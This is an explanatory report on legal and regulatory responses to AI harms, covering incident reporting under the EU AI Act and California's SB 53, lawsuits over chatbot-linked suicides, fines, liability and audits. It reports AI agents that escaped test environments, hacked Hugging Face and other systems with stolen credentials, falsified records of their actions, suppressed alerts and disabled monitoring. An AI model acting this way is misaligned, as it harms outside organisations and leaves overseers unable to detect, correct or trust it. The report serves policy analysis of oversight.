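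A very large penalty can make up for a low chance of discovery, but no penalty works if that chance is zero. Legislators have tried to raise the chance of discovery by requiring developers to report incidents to the authorities. These rules had an early trial in 2026, when AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta entered other organisations' computer systems during tests.

### What developers have to report

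The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. The Code of Practice sets deadlines for the first report. A developer has two days if its model helped cause a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid; five days for a serious cybersecurity breach; ten for a death; and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or the environment.

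*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, finds a gap in the Act's definition of a serious incident. Legislators first wrote the Act for AI systems with a specific purpose and added rules on general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared, but they never adapted the definition. It covers death and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. "Property" seems to mean physical objects, so a model that breaks into a company's servers and copies its data may not have caused a serious incident.

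The European Commission, which enforces these rules, has tried to close the gap with guidelines that also count serious cybersecurity breaches. The Code counts them too, but neither document binds a court. It is also unclear whether developers must report near misses, or incidents that involve only models they have never sold in Europe.

In California, SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

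- somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

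LawAI points out that the first three apply only after grave harm has happened. If a foreign government stole a developer's best model, the developer often wouldn't have to report it. The fourth can apply earlier, but it depends on a judgment about catastrophic risk that no developer can make with confidence. A company that doesn't want to report can usually find a reason to conclude that the risk hasn't increased enough.

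Even when a developer files a report, it may not help the state much. The developer has to state only when the incident happened, why it counts as critical and whether the company was using the model internally, along with a "short and plain" account of events. SB 53 doesn't authorise the Office of Emergency Services to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up. The office also can't pass a report to other developers whose models might have the same fault, and the public gets only a yearly summary.

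### How the 2026 incidents came to light

The best-known incident began in July 2026 with an OpenAI test of several models' hacking skills. One was an internal model that the company did not intend to release. The test environment should have been cut off from the internet, but agents running on the models got out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days and that they accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test.

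OpenAI did not notice in time to stop its agents. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the company says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July and said its agents had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw.

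OpenAI also reported the attack to the EU's AI Office. It could have argued that the Act didn't apply, because the internal model was responsible for most of the attack and had never been on the European market. But agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI had released that model on 9 July, while the incident was under way. LawAI thinks Sol's involvement probably brought the whole incident under the Act, including the internal model's part. If OpenAI had tested only the internal model, the EU would have had a much weaker claim to a report.

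California had no such claim, since state officials said SB 53's reporting duty did not apply. Nobody had died, and the damage was far below $1 billion. Some agents had falsified records of their own actions, which closely resembles the deception in the law's fourth category, but that category also requires a materially greater catastrophic risk. It is also unclear whether OpenAI trained the internal model with enough computing power for SB 53 to cover it.

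Two earlier incidents at OpenAI became public only after the one at Hugging Face:

| Incident | How it became known | Report to the EU's AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026: agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal passwords and other credentials | Became public after the Hugging Face attack | No |
| June 2026: an agent breached an Australian government health portal | Press reports on 23 September | OpenAI has not said |
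| July 2026: agents attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face told OpenAI, which announced it on 21 July | Yes |

Anthropic had similar trouble. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed with three other nonprofits against five AI companies, lists cases in which Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder and got around a paywall to reach vote counts from the state of Georgia. Anthropic disclosed the tip in October, about three months after it was sent, and the police called the delay unacceptable.

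In the Hugging Face case, the victim was the most useful in detecting the incident. A reporting law can't help much with an incident the developer hasn't noticed, and SB 53's 15-day reporting period starts only when the developer discovers it. A company with poor monitoring therefore has less to report than a careful rival with the same problems. To discourage developers from choosing not to look for incidents, LawAI wants California to require reasonable detection procedures and to make every autonomous cyberattack reportable, even if it causes no harm.

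Better detection may be hard to achieve. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. If models can interfere with monitoring, a developer could miss several incidents and honestly report none.

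### From the first questions to a lawsuit

California had received a complaint about OpenAI well before these incidents became public. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused the company of breaking SB 53 by releasing one of its coding models. OpenAI said it had complied, and the state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The Hugging Face attack got a more visible response. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of 15 states that demanded answers from OpenAI. On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena, a legal order to hand over information.

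California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays Politico's reporting, adds that Bonta already had some say over OpenAI's security through a binding agreement the company signed when he approved its restructuring in 2025. The agreement required, among other things, an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. The committee did not prevent the attack, but the agreement could give the state another way to enforce OpenAI's commitments.

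California Attorney General Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September and announced it the next day in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). According to Xinhua, OpenAI acknowledged to state investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, although it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Many of the others may have been harmless, such as an agent leaving its test environment and doing nothing, but the investigation gave the state a count about three times as high as the public one.

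According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI then refused to give details of all the incidents. It allegedly sent the state some public information, its own blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If this is accurate, a state can learn from a subpoena that a problem exists without learning much about its cause. An OpenAI spokesperson, however, told Boone that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and had published detailed technical and independent reports.

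The federal government was investigating too. CBS News reported in October that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations. Axios later reported that the agency was demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. Like California, the FTC was using an old power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices.

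Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, just under four months after the company announced the attack. This is quick for a large public lawsuit, though a judgment could still take years. The state wants a judge to make OpenAI stop the practices the state considers illegal, pay civil penalties, return any money it obtained improperly, and give up profits from the alleged violations. In *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026), Bonta says that without proper safeguards these models endanger anything connected to the internet.

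### Why California turned to older law

The title page of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the part of the Civil Code on public nuisances, which deals with interference in rights that a whole community shares. It doesn't cite SB 53, but that law could still play a part in the case, because a company that breaks another law in the course of business also commits an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

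The choice makes sense because SB 53's bans on false statements and broken promises mostly concern catastrophic risk, and Bonta's accusation against OpenAI is broader. He alleges that the company assured customers and the public that it tested its models in secure environments under constant watch, while it ignored its own policies and signs that agents had already escaped. A court can find such assurances misleading without deciding whether anybody faced a catastrophe. The older laws also let a judge order changes in how a company operates, whereas SB 53's main sanction for a developer that breaks its own framework is a fine.

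Before the lawsuit, Bonta's office had said it would apply several decades-old laws to AI, including the Unfair Competition Law, MLex reported. The lawsuit therefore gives some support to the view that existing law covers most of what AI companies might do wrong. It also shows that consumer law can serve outsiders, since Hugging Face did not have to be OpenAI's customer for the state to act. The state argues in its complaint that the public shouldn't bear the cost of protecting itself from AI companies' unsafe experiments, which is the argument economists make about externalities.

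But older law is typically enforced late. Brennen, Frazier and Vinals Musquera (2025), in *Are Existing Consumer Protections Enough for AI?*, examined how existing rules apply to AI in areas such as lending and insurance. They found that general bans on unfair and deceptive practices are typically reactive: the bans don't require audits or assessments in advance, and may not be enforced until somebody has suffered harm that the law recognises. Waiting for harm is tolerable with a break-in at one company, after which the state can demand better safeguards, but it is a poor way to handle a catastrophe.

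General laws are also vague about what a developer owes the public. A judge will have to decide whether testing a dangerous model in a poorly isolated environment is unfair, and whether an attack on one platform interferes with the rights of a community. OpenAI's spokesperson has said that the lawsuit seems to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. This may help OpenAI if the judge compares it with its competitors, but industry practice is a poor standard if every company's models escape. If California had a rule on how to isolate such tests, the state would only need to show that OpenAI had broken it.

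Criminal law is even less certain. LawAI thinks prosecutors could plausibly apply the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, to break-ins by AI agents. They would have to prove intent, which is difficult when no employee told the agents to attack anyone. LawAI wants Congress to extend the law to developers who recklessly cause such break-ins.

### Whether the penalties exceed the gain

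As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer gains $50 million by releasing a model early, without a test that its safety framework requires. If the authorities punish half of such breaches, the fine has to exceed $100 million to make the breach unprofitable. If they discover half but can prove only 60% of those, they punish 30% of breaches, and the fine has to exceed about $167 million.

A gain of $50 million is plausible for a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue. If releasing a week early raised its revenue by 5% for that week, it would bring in about $48 million extra. The table shows what such a company could expect to pay under three laws if it had a 50% chance of punishment.

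| Law | Maximum fine | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $0.5 million |
| Unfair Competition Law, 80 violations by two defendants | $0.4 million | $0.2 million |
| EU AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover | $1.5 billion | $750 million |

SB 53's maximum fine per violation is about what this company would earn in 11 minutes. The fines would deter the early release only if a court found more than a hundred separate violations, which is hard to imagine for one missing test.

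The maximum penalty under the Unfair Competition Law depends almost entirely on how a court counts violations. The limit is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and California has sued both the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. If each of 80 losses of control is one violation, the maximum is $400,000. If a court counted a misleading statement separately for each of a million people who saw it, the maximum would be $5 billion. Courts have used large counts before. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, because individual marketing materials counted as separate violations.

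Europe's maximum fine looks large enough to deter breaches. The AI Act lets the Commission fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum would deter a $50 million breach even if the developer had only about a one-in-thirty chance of paying it. However, regulators seldom impose the maximum. A tenth of it, $150 million, would still be enough with a 50% chance of punishment but not with a 25% chance. The Commission also gained the power to impose these fines only on 2 August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face.

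Even Europe's fines may be too small to deter developers racing for a much larger gain. If a company expects to gain $5 billion by reaching a milestone first and has a 50% chance of being punished, the fine would need to exceed $10 billion to deter it. That is nearly seven times the maximum for a company of this size. Fines that deter an ordinary early release could therefore fail in the kind of race that worries people most.

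### Court orders, reputation and the incentive to hide

Besides fines, an order to stop a test or delay a release can take away a company's head start, even when nobody can calculate what the company gained. California's request for such an order may be the most valuable part of its lawsuit. Its demand that the company give up profits will probably be harder to apply, because a test that goes wrong doesn't earn anything directly, and the state would have to show which later income came from the unsafe practices.

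Damage to a company's reputation is less predictable. The highest claim about the size of the ChatGPT boycott, which was doubtful, implied a loss of about 3% of OpenAI's revenue target, roughly the same share as Europe's maximum fine. Business customers might react more strongly if a developer's agents broke into other companies, because these customers give such agents access to their own systems.

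OpenAI changed its conduct before any court ordered it to. In a report on 26 August, it said it was building more isolated test environments, tightening restrictions on internet access and adding monitoring, according to Xinhua. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations in October. These measures change how the companies test their models, not just their documents, so they could make another break-in less likely. Fines can't explain the changes, since no court had imposed any. Embarrassment and the companies' own alarm probably explain much of the change, but Alabama had announced its subpoena two days before OpenAI's report, so the prospect of legal trouble may also have helped.

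Higher fines give companies more reason not to report incidents. Aviation addresses this by protecting people who report incidents from some sanctions. LawAI suggests a softer version for Europe, in which the AI Office would treat developers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith and would focus on monitoring them rather than fining them. The Code already states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

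A developer's incentive to report an incident depends on how much larger the penalty is for hiding it. Suppose a developer pays $20 million for an incident it reports and $200 million for one it hides, and the authorities discover a quarter of hidden incidents. Hiding an incident then costs $50 million on average, so reporting is cheaper. If the penalty for hiding were only $60 million, hiding would cost $15 million on average and would be cheaper than reporting. California could widen the difference by raising the fine for failing to report, but SB 53's limit of $1 million per violation allows almost no difference.

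## Lawsuits and child-safety laws for chatbots

Injured people and their families can sue a developer without waiting for an authority to act. The best-known private lawsuits over AI concern people, several of them teenagers, who died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots. If outside pressure can make AI safer at all, it should do so in these cases, because the harm falls on users, the victims are identifiable and have grieving families, and a record of the conversation usually survives.

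In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose app lets people talk with invented characters. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had taken his own life after becoming dependent on some of these characters. According to Tech Policy Press' *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Et Al*, she accused the company of knowing that its design was dangerous and also sued its two founders and Google. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his death. In *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*, Batt and Dinçer (2025) counted seven more suits against OpenAI that November.

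A San Francisco court grouped a dozen such cases in early 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises the motion to group them, which described eight of the cases. Five of the eight concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, and only two involved minors. Measures that protect only children would therefore not have helped most of these people.

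*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 new complaints against OpenAI over two days in October 2026, five from private plaintiffs and eight from state attorneys general.

### Which pressure came before which change

| Date | Pressure | Change to the product |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI | At about the same time, Character.AI announces suicide-prevention pop-ups and tighter limits for minors |
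| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI | Within days, it announces a separate model for teenagers and plans for parental controls |
| 26 August 2025 | Raine's parents sue OpenAI | The same day, OpenAI publishes plans for better crisis responses |
| 16 September 2025 | Garcia and Raine's father testify in the US Senate | The same day, OpenAI says it is building a system to estimate users' ages |
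| 29 September 2025 | California's legislature has passed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots | OpenAI launches parental controls |
| 13 October 2025 | Governor Newsom signs SB 243 | |
| 29 October 2025 | Two senators have just proposed banning AI companions for minors | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November |
| January 2026 | SB 243 takes effect, and Character.AI settles with Garcia and other families | OpenAI begins using age estimates in ChatGPT |

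The main changes came after lawsuits and publicity but before the law. Lost sales are unlikely to explain OpenAI's actions, since ChatGPT was still gaining users quickly in autumn 2025.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that on the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post that covered better blocking of harmful content and easier access to emergency services. A company can't design new safeguards in a day, so OpenAI must have started work on some of them before the suit. The lawsuit may have affected the timing more than the plans. But the same sequence happened repeatedly at two companies, so it is hard to believe that the suits and the news stories about them had no effect.

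Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats is the strongest example. It took away the app's main feature from a whole group of customers, and SB 243 did not require the ban. When the company announced it, it mentioned news reports and questions from regulators. The company had also known since May that Garcia's case could go ahead, after a judge refused to dismiss most of it.

### What the child-safety laws add

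SB 243 applies to companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that respond in a humanlike way and can meet a person's social needs. This definition may well cover ChatGPT too. Operators must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise. They must also have a published procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, including referring at-risk users to a crisis service. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. It must also take reasonable steps to prevent the chatbot from showing that user sexually explicit images.

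Anyone injured because an operator broke these rules can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. This means many more people could enforce SB 243 than SB 53, which lets only the attorney general seek fines. A similar New York law, in force since November 2025, also requires a crisis procedure and regular reminders, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

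The rules for children depend on whether the operator knows that a user is a child, so a company that never asks about age avoids some of its duties. Another California law should narrow this gap from January 2027 by requiring phones and app stores to pass a user's age range to apps. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept companion chatbots from children unless the operator could show that the chatbots weren't foreseeably capable of certain harms. He feared that the bill would amount to a ban.

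Like SB 53, these laws probably do more to keep safeguards in place than to create them.

### Whether the safeguards work

In *Chatbots and Mental Health*, De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues studied real conversations with two companion apps and tested several others. A small but significant minority of the conversations involved a mental health crisis, and the apps often failed to recognise distress or respond appropriately. In a separate experiment, consumers reacted badly to risky and unhelpful replies. Customers could therefore put some pressure on these companies, though people who receive dangerous replies during a crisis may be the least able to complain.

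In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. The failure rate therefore fell from 23% to 9%, or by about three fifths. That would be a large improvement if it carried over to real use. However, OpenAI wrote the test and decided what counted as a good answer, and models can behave differently when a conversation looks like a test.

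In November 2025, Common Sense Media and researchers at Stanford judged the leading chatbots, including ChatGPT, unsafe for supporting teenagers' mental health. The chatbots had become better at handling explicit mentions of suicide, but they missed warning signs that built up over a long conversation. OpenAI had admitted in August that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, which is mostly how the people in these lawsuits used chatbots. Parental controls can also be easy to bypass. A Washington Post columnist got around OpenAI's in about five minutes by signing out and opening a new account.

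None of this measures whether fewer people are harmed. From July 2027, SB 243 will require operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, but a high number could mean the safeguards work or many users are in danger. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times. Such referrals would raise the count reported under SB 243, even though Raine died.

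### How paying for harm is meant to prevent it

A lawsuit can compensate a family after a death, but economists are interested in lawsuits mainly because the threat of paying damages should make companies more careful beforehand. As with fines, the effect depends on how often companies have to pay.

Suppose a better system for detecting crises would prevent five deaths a year, and courts award $10 million for each death. The system is worth having if it costs less than $50 million a year. But if only one family in five sues and wins, the system saves the developer only $10 million a year in damages, so the developer would not spend $20 million a year on it. A court could correct this by making the developer pay five times the harm whenever it loses. The amount beyond the actual loss would be punitive damages, which courts normally award for outrageous conduct rather than to make up for cases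 that victims' families don't bring or win.

The standard for liability also matters. Under negligence, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so a family suing it must show what a careful company would have done. Under strict liability, the developer may have to pay even if it was careful. Strict liability has an advantage for AI because judges and juries know little about training models. A developer that must pay even when it was careful has a reason to take every worthwhile precaution, including ones outsiders haven't heard of.

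Liability can also make a company too cautious. The Free Speech Center's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI* argues that developers facing broad liability for a chatbot's advice will restrict what it can say, starting with some of the information users find most useful. A chatbot that ends every conversation about suicide might protect its maker from a lawsuit but leave a lonely person with nobody to talk to, and the people it would have helped can't sue for losing that help.

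### What a family has to prove

Raine's parents brought claims for negligence, wrongful death and strict product liability. For the last of these, a claimant broadly has to show four things:

- the chatbot is a *product*, and not just a service or a set of ideas;
- its design was *defective*;
- the defect *caused* the injury;
- the injury is of a kind that the law compensates.

*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the Raines call ChatGPT defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. Claimants can also point to a safer design the company could have used. For example, according to Bloomberg Law, the Raines say that OpenAI already had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm.

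Causation is usually the hardest part of these claims to prove. OpenAI says Raine told ChatGPT he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, and that ChatGPT did not cause his death. His parents don't have to prove the chatbot was the only cause, but they must show it was a substantial one. Law360's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), written from the defence's point of view, lists causation, injury and the need for a feasible safer design among the traditional rules that still limit these claims.

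The lawyers in the October 2026 case of Mathias Habib, who died at 15, seem to have prepared for this defence. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, says he had no history of mental health problems and that police found no family or emotional cause for his death.

### The defences, and what judges have made of them

OpenAI also blames misuse, noting that its terms required minors to have a parent's permission. This defence is weak if the misuse was foreseeable, and a company with hundreds of millions of users should expect some of them to be unhappy teenagers. A 2025 California law bars a related defence, that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Developers can still dispute causation or argue that someone else was partly at fault.

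Free speech is a more serious defence. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protects its users' right to receive what its chatbots produce. In May 2025, the judge in Garcia's case ruled that the company could raise its users' rights, but said she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech at that stage. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* explains that she treated the app as a product to the extent that the alleged defects came from its design rather than the ideas it expressed. She also let claims against Google proceed, because Garcia had plausibly alleged that Google supplied technology for the app and knew of the danger.

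A chatbot's design is hard to separate from the ideas it expresses. *The Listener's First Amendment* (Dobson Santiago, 2026) argues that a companion chatbot that keeps a lonely teenager talking through manipulative messages is defective because of what it communicates, unlike a lawnmower without a blade guard. R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech* adds that almost everything an AI system does reflects some design decision, so claims about "design" could remove the protection for speech entirely. This worry is fair for claims that a chatbot was too warm or too persuasive, but much weaker for claims about missing age checks or a company ignoring its own system's warning that a user was in danger.

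Another possible defence is Section 230, a 1996 American law that protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. The protection fits chatbots badly because they write their own answers. Fortune (2025) reported in October that no court had yet decided whether the law covers AI-generated content. AI companies haven't been eager to find out, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* suggests two reasons: they could lose the protection in a bad ruling, and they have been able to win on other grounds. Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* describes a social media addiction case against Meta and YouTube in which the court rejected both this defence and the free speech one by distinguishing design from content.

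So far, courts have mostly ruled on whether these lawsuits can proceed. Garcia's case against Character.AI settled before a trial or any appeals court review, so it set no precedent. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a case against OpenAI over a murder-suicide, or to pause it while a similar case went through state court. People have also sued AI companies over false statements about them. OpenAI won such a case in Georgia in 2025, but Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Google failed to get another dismissed in July 2026.

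Some of these cases could make developers responsible for harm to people who never chose their products. In the murder-suicide, a man whose delusions ChatGPT allegedly encouraged killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Courthouse News reports that a bank acting for her estate has also sued OpenAI.

### Why lawsuits are weaker against catastrophes

A widow suing OpenAI over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's response that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone in a way that would have prevented the shooting. If courts accept this defense, a developer could argue much the same after a larger attack, for example if someone used its model to make a biological weapon.

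Causation would probably be harder to prove if someone used a model to help start an epidemic. Raine's parents had his conversations with the chatbot, but investigators of an epidemic might not know who started it, let alone which model that person used. If the attacker ran an open-weight model on their own computer, its developer might have no record of it.

Even a perfect case would run into the judgment-proof problem, because a catastrophe could cost far more than the developer owns.

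*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by law professor Gabriel Weil, proposes that courts award punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to causing much greater harm. Courts would then be charging for the risk of a catastrophe before it happens, because they can't collect damages afterward.

Suppose, for example, that a fault gives a model a 10% chance of causing a $50 million break-in and a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected damage from the disaster is $100 million. The developer would never pay for the disaster, but it would face the right incentive if it had to pay an extra $1 billion whenever the break-in happened, because a 10% chance of paying $1 billion also has an expected cost of $100 million.

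American courts would resist an award like that. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and $1 billion is 20 times the victim's loss. Nine times the loss would be $450 million, which covers less than half of the catastrophic risk. Courts also usually require malice or recklessness, but Weil would drop that requirement for these cases.

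Estimating the chance of disaster is an even bigger problem. If the true chance were one in a million, the right figure would be $100 million rather than $1 billion, and a jury would have no good way to tell which estimate was right. The method also works only if a smaller accident happens first and somebody is willing to sue over it. Hugging Face might have a promising case after the attack by OpenAI's agents, but a company may not want to spend years in court against an important partner.

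Weil also favours making developers of dangerous systems buy liability insurance. This would partly solve the problem of timing, because an insurer sets the premium before any harm occurs and can offer a lower one in return for tests or better security. It would also stop small developers from risking damage they could never pay for. But it only works if insurers can provide the coverage, and the complaint from Irreplaceable Education Fund and its partners cites a warning in Anthropic's November 2026 share-sale documents that the entire insurance industry may be unable to underwrite an AI catastrophe.

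American nuclear plants deal with a similar problem by buying private insurance and sharing the cost of a larger accident, up to a total of about $16 billion. A pool like this could cover a very bad cyberattack and would give each developer a reason to worry about its rivals' safety. It would be far too small for the $10 trillion disaster, so insurance is best suited to harms between a single death and a global catastrophe.

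### The suit to halt frontier development

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The four nonprofits asked for no money, to avoid the problem of late payment. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models.

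The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which the state's attorney general used against OpenAI four days later. Private plaintiffs can't collect damages or fines under this law, but they can ask a court to stop an unlawful or unfair practice. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) says the complaint lists five such practices, including the development of superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

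Much of the complaint's evidence comes from the defendants. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25%. It also quotes similar warnings from Sam Altman and Elon Musk. These statements make it awkward for the companies to call the danger imaginary. But Amodei's figure is a guess, and a judge could believe every warning and still doubt that the law forbids the companies' work.

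The nonprofits face several legal obstacles. They must show that they lost money or property because of the companies' conduct. California's Supreme Court made this easier in 2023 by letting organisations count staff time they had to divert to a problem, except time spent on the lawsuit. The companies can also point out that California's legislature considered frontier AI and chose to require disclosure rather than ban development. That argument isn't decisive, because a practice can be unfair even if no other law prohibits it, but a judge may be reluctant to order such a drastic measure when legislators have declined to.

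An order would also need to define which models are too advanced, and it would bind only five companies. The lawsuit is more likely to help by giving the plaintiffs access to evidence. If the judge lets the case proceed, they could demand internal documents and question executives under oath about risks the companies have so far described mostly in interviews.

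## Required audits, safety standards and limits on development

No legislature has set a limit on frontier AI development, so a judge who halted it would have to set one. Several legislators now want to do so themselves, with proposals ranging from placing inspectors inside AI companies to banning the most powerful systems. In early December 2026, the only such measure already in California law was the mildest, a voluntary audit.

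| Rule | Status | Who decides | On what evidence | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary audit (SB 813) | Law in California | The developer, then its auditor | The auditor's tests | Nothing, unless it wants an audit |
| Evaluators inside the company (AB 1) | Proposed | The state, which assigns them | What they see as insiders | Admit them, and assess models before using or releasing them |
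| Safety standard before release | Proposed | A government agency | Test results | Hold back a model that fails |
| Waiting period (SB 27, Amodei) | Proposed | Legislators or an agency | The date of the model's last change | Keep the new model out of AI research for a time |
| Limit on computing power (SB 27) | Proposed | Legislators, then a state office | Records of computer use | Keep AI research below a set share |
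| Ban (Sanders-Casar bill) | Proposed | Congress | What the system can do | Stop |

### Audits that a company can decline

SB 813 creates a class of state-approved auditors called independent verification organisations. The state has until May 2027 to publish its criteria for choosing them. As Moses points out, the law doesn't require frontier developers to hire one. A developer that does gains a modest advantage if it is later sued, because the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" its liability. Another new law, AB 1405, will require AI auditors to join a state registry and meet standards of independence from 2029, but it doesn't require anyone to have an audit either. Illinois will go further by making audits compulsory.

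When audits are voluntary, companies that expect to fail can skip them, and the public may never learn why. Auditors also want to be hired again. Rif Saurous of the evaluator METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).

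In September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered his administration to recommend ways to fix this, and it published its recommendations on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes that the state set baseline safety standards itself and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It also proposes that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement.

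The recommendations on auditors are the most practical. Lost Coast Outpost reports that the state would license auditors and could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or expertise. The state would also consider assigning auditors to companies, so that a company could no longer pick a lenient one. The threat of losing a licence, like the repayments that Bova and colleagues recommended for careless private regulators, works only if somebody discovers what the auditor missed.

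### Evaluators inside the company

None of these recommendations is binding yet, but on 7 December California legislators introduced bills that would put many of them into law. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) summarises AB 1, which would strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally, as well as before releasing them. Developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development would also have to accept "embedded evaluators", outside experts whom the state assigns to work inside the company.

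AB 1 would cut the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 24 hours, or to one hour if lives are at imminent risk. It would also cover incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. The state's Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or obtain information about it. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *RTFB* that AB 1 would lower SB 53's compute threshold to 10^25 operations, the European level, and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk in itself.

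An embedded evaluator could see much that outside critics like the Midas Project can't. With an employee's access, the evaluator might notice a badly isolated test environment or a monitoring system that nobody was watching before any agent escaped.

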